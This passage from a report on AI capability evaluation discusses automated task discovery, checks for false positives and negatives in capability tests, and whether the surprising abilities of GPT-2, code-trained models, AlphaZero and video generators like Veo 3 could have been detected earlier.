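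When OpenAI's GPT-4o both proposed and attempted the tasks, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new ones, at about $0.10 each. They ranged from logic puzzles to interpreting legal texts. GPT-4o solved a riddle with 17 clues but failed to make three simple changes to a sentence. About 20% of its proposals were still new at the end, so the search had not covered everything. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced 2,873 tasks when it replaced GPT-4o as the proposer, many of them more unusual, so the results depend on which model proposes the tasks.

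Human reviewers judged 92.2% of the GPT-4o tasks clear and valid. Automatic scoring agreed with the reviewers fairly well, with an F1 of 0.86, but was more likely to pass a wrong answer than to fail a right one. Agreement was lower on very difficult tasks, which is a serious weakness in a search for surprising skills.

One success that Lu and colleagues highlight is doubtful. GPT-4o had to identify a solid from its front, side and top views. The front view showed a 4-unit square with a 3-unit triangle on top, for a height of 7, but the side view gave a height of 5, so no object fits both. GPT-4o's answer, a pyramid with a height of 3 and a total height of 5, contradicts itself.

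The system can produce a useful list of things to check, and Lu and colleagues recommend using it to supplement existing tests. But it can't show whether GPT-4o was trained for a particular skill, because OpenAI has not published detailed information about the model's training.

### Checking for false negatives and false positives

When a model fails a test, researchers can try other prompts, allow more attempts, measure the probability it assigns to the correct answer, or fine-tune it lightly. If it succeeds with another prompt or more attempts, the original result was a false negative. Success after fine-tuning is more ambiguous, since the training may have added the skill.

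A surprising success needs different checks, because the test questions may have leaked into the training data and the model may be remembering answers instead of working them out. Schaeffer and colleagues suspected such a leak when one model family, INCITE, didn't quite fit the pattern of the others in their study of multiple-choice tests. Writing new questions, or changing the numbers in old ones, is a more direct check. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that a sudden improvement is more convincing if it also appears with other prompts and scoring methods, and on separate subsets of the questions.

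An apparent skill may also come from another component of the system, such as the language model that rewrites Veo 3's prompts. Researchers can test that component alone or, if the developer allows it, switch it off. Testing with new questions wouldn't reveal this problem, because the other component could answer those too.

Using more prompts and attempts makes testers less likely to miss a skill but more likely to see a lucky success. For a potentially dangerous skill, it makes sense to search widely first, then check whether any success repeats on new questions with the prompt fixed in advance.

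## Which of the four cases could have been detected earlier

To foresee one of these results, an observer would have needed a published hint of the skill, a test that could measure it, and a way to look for it that took few resources, such as testing a smaller model or searching the training data. "Earlier" here means before the publication that made each case well known: the GPT-2 paper in February 2019, Fu's blog post on code in December 2022, the AlphaZero preprint in December 2017, and, for video, the Sora report in February 2024 and the Veo 3 study in September 2025.

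### Signs in print before GPT-2

*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) describes a language model trained on 82 million Amazon product reviews. The model read text one byte (about one letter) at a time and learned only to predict the next byte. After it read a passage, its internal state was a set of 4,096 numbers, and the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell from these whether the passage was positive or negative.

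A threshold on one of the 4,096 numbers correctly classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews as favourable or unfavourable, compared with 92.88% for all of them together. When the researchers held that number at its positive or negative extreme, the model wrote mostly favourable or mostly unfavourable reviews.

The researchers had chosen product reviews because they hoped the model would learn sentiment, so the skill itself was not a surprise. They had not planned for the model to store nearly all its information about sentiment in one number, even though it was trained without labels. Reviewers who like a product use different words from those who don't, so tracking sentiment helps predict the text that follows. The GPT-2 paper later applied the same reasoning to translation.

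Liu, Saleh and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Wikipedia by Summarizing Long Sequences*, came closer to translation. They trained models to write the opening section of a Wikipedia article from the web pages it cites and from search results, using about 2.3 million articles. In the output, they noticed "an unexpected side-effect": the models could write names in other languages, such as the Hindi for Rohit Viswanath. The names were often correct, and often missing from the real Wikipedia article. The models also sometimes chose the wrong language, for example by putting an English name into Ukrainian, so they were not simply copying the names from the source pages.

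Wikipedia articles often open with the subject's name in its original script, so the training text contained many examples of names in other scripts. Anyone who had looked for these examples could have predicted that the model would learn to write such names. But Liu and colleagues did not measure how often the names were right, and writing a name in another script is much easier than translating a sentence.

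The most direct sign came from the first GPT model, which Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, described in 2018. They trained it on more than 7,000 unpublished books and then fine-tuned it for each task. They also tested it without fine-tuning, at several points during its training on the books. Because GPT could only give probabilities for text, they had to turn each task into a comparison of probabilities:

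| Task | How the researchers got an answer |
|---|---|
| Is this sentence grammatical? | Yes if the average log-probability of its tokens is above a threshold |
| Is this film review positive? | Add the word "very", then see whether "positive" or "negative" is more probable |
| Exam questions about a passage | Pick the option with the highest average log-probability |
| Who does this pronoun refer to? | Replace the pronoun with each candidate and see which makes the rest of the text more probable |

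They put the results on a common scale. If $s$ is the model's score, $g$ the score from guessing and $b$ the best score by any single model at the time, the scaled score is

$$\frac{s-g}{b-g}$$

A model that gets 60% on a task where guessing gives 50% and the best model gets 90% would therefore score 0.25. On all four tasks, GPT's scores rose steadily as it trained on more books. The researchers proposed that a text predictor learns to do tasks because this improves its predictions, and this explanation became the central idea of the GPT-2 paper.

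After 2018, a careful reader had good reason to expect a larger text predictor to perform more tasks without fine-tuning, but would have found it harder to guess which ones. None of the four tasks required GPT to write anything, and the books it was trained on were mostly fiction in genres such as fantasy and romance, where labels like "TL;DR" must be rare. Someone who had asked it to translate into French or summarize text would probably have concluded that it could do neither.

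Suitable tests existed for translation and summarization, since the translation test dates from 2014 and the collection of news summaries from 2016. No good test for factual questions was available until 2019, so earlier researchers had used only selected examples to show language models answering them.

### What GPT-2's smaller versions could do

The smallest of the four GPT-2 models has the same design as the first GPT. Its scores therefore give a rough idea of what OpenAI would have found in 2018 if it had trained its existing model on web pages instead of books. These are the percentages of correct answers, by number of weights:

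| Test | For comparison | 117 million | 345 million | 762 million | 1,542 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing noun in a children's book | 85.7 (earlier best) | 87.65 | 92.35 | 93.45 | 93.30 |
| Missing name in a children's book | 82.3 (earlier best) | 83.4 | 87.1 | 88.0 | 89.05 |
| Last word of a long passage | 59.23 (earlier best) | 45.99 | 55.48 | 60.12 | 63.24 |
| Factual questions | 1.0 (trivial baseline) | about 0.8 | – | – | 4.1 |

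The smallest model already beat the previous best results on two tests that required choosing a missing noun or name from ten words. Predicting the last word of a passage took more capacity, but the smallest model still got nearly half of the words right, and scores rose smoothly with model size. All three tests are close to the models' training task.

On factual questions, the smallest model did no better than a program that always gives the most common answer to each type of question, such as "who" or "where". It answered about 0.8% of the questions correctly, and Radford and colleagues report that the largest model answered 5.3 times as many. An answer counted only if it matched the expected one exactly. One of the researchers tried 100 of the questions and got 14 right.

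A test of the smallest model would therefore have missed the skill. The same is probably true of translation, since Radford and colleagues say that language models beat trivial baselines on both tasks only once they have enough capacity.

Checking only the answers a model was most confident about might have revealed factual knowledge in the smaller models. The largest model was right 63.1% of the time on the 1% of questions it was most confident about, and these supplied about 15% of all its correct answers. The check would have worked on a smaller model if its few correct answers were also among its most confident ones, but the GPT-2 paper gives no such figures for the other sizes.

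Searching the training text does not depend on model size. Someone at OpenAI could have searched WebText for phrases such as "which translates as" and for the label "TL;DR" before training any model on it. The search would have produced a list of tasks to test, including translation and summarization, but would not have shown how well a model of a given size would do them.

### The code comparison was possible by the end of 2020

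The idea that code might help with ordinary language was in print more than two years before Fu's blog post. In *Learning Music Helps You Read*, Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2020) trained small LSTMs, an older type of network, on data that was not human language. They then froze most of each network's weights, retrained only the part that turns words into lists of numbers, and measured how well the network predicted Spanish. Because this let the network learn Spanish vocabulary but not grammar, any advantage had to come from structure it had learned earlier.

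They measured prediction by perplexity, which comes directly from the loss:

$$\text{perplexity} = e^{\text{average loss per token}}$$

A perplexity of 139 means that the network is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 139 equally likely words. Lower is better. These are the averages over five training runs:

| Training data | Tokens (millions) | Perplexity on Spanish |
|---|---|---|
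| Random words, all equally common | 100 | 514 |
| Random words, with the frequencies of real Spanish | 100 | 493 |
| Classical piano music | 23 | 256 |
| Artificial symbols in nested pairs, like brackets | 100 | 171 |
| Java programs without comments | 9.5 | 139 |

Java gave the best result in the table, though it had less than a tenth as much data as the random words. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky had removed the comments from the programs, so English explanations can't account for the result.

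This was evidence that code shares some structure with human language, but it was weak evidence for what Fu later proposed. Code was compared with random words, so the result doesn't show that a developer should replace real text with code. The task was also predicting Spanish, which is not reasoning. And training on paired symbols that didn't nest worked as well as training on nested pairs, so a network could get much of the benefit from data far simpler than a program.

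The materials for a controlled comparison were available by the end of 2020. Petty and colleagues built their training mixtures from two public datasets, C4 and the code in The Pile, the newer of which was released that year. Their models had 374 million weights, slightly more than the second-smallest GPT-2 model of 2019. The researchers estimate that repeating all their training would take about 750 TPU-days, or a little over a week on 100 of Google's AI chips. Generating AlphaZero's chess games in 2017 took 5,000 chips for nine hours, or about 1,900 chip-days, although those chips were an earlier generation.

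Only some of the tests existed in 2020. COGS was published that year, but code clearly helped only on COGS-vf, a version with simpler formulas that other researchers published in 2022. A team working in 2020 would therefore have missed the best evidence that code helps with anything besides arithmetic, unless it had simplified the formulas itself. Arithmetic was easy to test, and Brown and colleagues had already tested it with GPT-3. General-knowledge questions were just as easy to write.

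Such a team would most likely have found what Petty and colleagues found later, that code improves arithmetic and harms general knowledge. Before the claim that code improves reasoning in general became popular, this result would have shown that it was overstated. It would not have settled Fu's narrower conjecture about written chains of reasoning, which researchers can test only on larger models.

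Searching the training data would not have helped here. It can show how much code a model has read, but testing the claim about what happens without that code requires another training run.

### AlphaZero had little to detect

DeepMind had planned AlphaZero's breadth, and most of the method was already public. AlphaGo Zero, from October 2017, had learned Go entirely from games against itself, and the AlphaZero preprint followed less than two months later. Because the method needed no human games, it was tied to Go mainly by the rules, the format of the board and moves, and the use of Go's symmetry.

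It was still uncertain whether the method would work well enough at chess. DeepMind could test this immediately because strong chess and shogi programs were available as opponents. Starting with a small version on a simple game, like the one Fujita later trained, would have taken little compute, but success at Connect 4 would hardly have persuaded anyone that the method could beat Stockfish.

Inspecting AlphaGo Zero would not have revealed skill at chess, because its network could not take in a chess position or output a chess move. There was also no collection of human games to search. An observer in October 2017 could have predicted that someone would get the method to work in chess, but that would have been a forecast about future research rather than detection of a skill a model already had.

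### Early signs for video generators

The best early sign for video was that a model trained only to remove noise could also edit. This was known before 2024, since OpenAI changed the style and setting of Sora's clips with an existing technique for diffusion models. Anyone could also have drawn Wiedemer and colleagues' analogy between video models and language models after GPT-3 appeared in 2020.

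Neither is evidence that a generator had learned depth, segmentation or object permanence. Sora's 2024 report claimed object permanence but did not measure it, and Wiedemer and colleagues' scores for segmentation date from 2025, so it is uncertain how early these skills could have been found. For edges and segmentation, at least, researchers already had photographs with outlines drawn by people to use as tests. They still needed a generator that would accept a picture and an instruction.

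Google announced the video generator Veo 2 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025, then announced Veo 3 in May and released it in July. Outsiders therefore had only about a month to test Veo 2 before Google announced Veo 3, although Google had longer.

Tests of Veo 2 would have given mixed evidence of what Veo 3 could do. Veo 2 solved 14% of small mazes within ten attempts, and by Wiedemer and colleagues' standard, any success suggests that a model has the ability. A tester could reasonably have predicted that Veo 3 would solve more mazes, but would have had little reason to predict 78%. Veo 2 did about as well as chance when asked to separate and line up animals, so the tester would have had no reason to expect Veo 3's much better result.

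Partial credit for legal moves would have made the maze results more informative. Suppose that a maze needs eight correct moves in a row and that each succeeds independently with probability $q$, so that the chance of solving it is $q^8$. The estimated success rates per attempt were 1.5% for Veo 2 and 14% for Veo 3, which gives

$$q_{\text{Veo 2}} = 0.015^{1/8} \approx 0.59, \qquad q_{\text{Veo 3}} = 0.14^{1/8} \approx 0.78$$

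The number of moves is invented, and real moves are not independent, but the example shows how a moderate improvement in single moves can produce a ninefold improvement in solved mazes. A tester who had counted legal moves would have seen that Veo 2 had already made progress towards solving mazes.

Even then, testing one model would have measured its skills without showing a trend. To forecast Veo 3's skills, a tester would have needed several sizes of Veo 2 or copies saved during its training, which only Google could have provided. Strict scoring could also have hidden skills. Guo and colleagues found that most video models have trouble keeping the camera still when a prompt asks for it, so they relaxed their scoring criteria. A program that compares a video with a fixed picture would count a moving camera as a failure, even if the model had handled the objects correctly.

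As for searching the training data, Google could have looked for clips of people solving mazes or tracing outlines, but outsiders could not.

### How many signs came to nothing

These signs are easy to recognise now because the results are known. Someone reading the same papers at the time would also have seen signs that turned out to be false and would have had to decide which to believe.

The sentiment model did less well at other language tasks than a reader in 2017 might have expected from how well it recognised sentiment. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever tested it on ten datasets, and it beat the best earlier result on three. All three consisted of single sentences from film or product reviews, and two drew on the same film reviews. On Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses, it got 95.22% right, slightly less than a simple method that counts short phrases. Multiplying the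 labelled examples by 10,000 improved its accuracy there by little more than one percentage point. On a test of whether two sentences have similar meanings, it did clearly worse than earlier systems.

The table lists six signs from the years around GPT-2, with the broad prediction that an enthusiastic reader might have drawn from each:

| Sign | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Skip-thought vectors, from a model that predicts neighbouring sentences in books (2015) | The model's representation of a sentence will serve for any task | Systems trained for each task stayed ahead |
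| The sentiment model (2017) | It will do well at language tasks in general | It beat the best earlier result on 3 of 10 datasets |
| Names in other languages (2018) | Text models will learn to translate | GPT-2 did so badly, GPT-3 much better |
| GPT's rising scores without fine-tuning (2018) | Larger text predictors will do more tasks | GPT-2 and GPT-3 did |
| Joint training on 10 or 17 tasks (2018) | Adding more labelled tasks will produce a general system | Gains were modest at the time |
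| Music and paired symbols (2020) | Any structured data will improve a language model | The evidence showed only that it beats random words |

By this count, two predictions came true within about two years and four were false alarms. The count is rough because joint training is a borderline case, which helped some tasks and hurt others. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues report one comparison in which it raised a system's average on a set of language tasks from 64.8 to 68.9 but cut its score for judging grammar from 35.0 to 18.9. Training on many tasks also became much more successful later, as instruction tuning, so someone who waited longer might not call it a false alarm.

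It also matters how broad the prediction is. The sentiment model was a false alarm about its own abilities, but a reader who took it as a sign that text predictors in general would pick up untrained skills was right. Predictions this vague are hard to get wrong. A more precise prediction would have failed if it had said, for example, that GPT-2 would translate into French better than a word-by-word dictionary.

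The real number of false alarms was almost certainly higher. Later papers cite the early results that led to later findings, and researchers who look for an unexpected skill and don't find one often have nothing to publish. Reading a model's output, which is how Liu and colleagues noticed the names, can also create false impressions. When they gave another of their models only the title "Wings over Kansas", the name of an aviation website, it wrote fluent articles about an album that topped the charts, a show co-hosted by Mel Brooks and a 2010 film. A reader who judged by fluency would have credited the model with knowledge it didn't have.

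The other cases also had false alarms. A reader who took AlphaZero as a sign that a network trained on one board game could play others would have been wrong about most of the pairs of games Soemers and colleagues later tested. Sora's lifelike videos led to predictions about physics that its scores did not support.

The verdicts below therefore concern what an observer could have justified at the time:

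| Case | Sign in print | Suitable test | Smaller model or data search | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Yes, from 2017 | Yes for translation and summaries, no for factual questions until 2019 | A data search would have listed the tasks; a smaller model would have missed the harder ones | The general direction was foreseeable, but not how good each skill would be |
| Code and reasoning | Weak, from 2020 | Partly | A small model would have been enough for arithmetic and general knowledge; a data search would not have helped | Researchers could have shown the mixed effects by about 2021, but not settled the claim about large models |
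| AlphaZero | Yes, AlphaGo Zero in October 2017 | Yes, matches against champion programs | A small version would have been weak evidence; there were no human games to search | Little to detect, because the breadth was planned |
| Sora and Veo 3 | Yes for editing, uncertain for other skills | Yes for edges and segmentation | Veo 2 showed some skill at mazes and none at counting animals; only the developers could search the data | Some skills were detectable one model earlier, but the size of the improvement was not |
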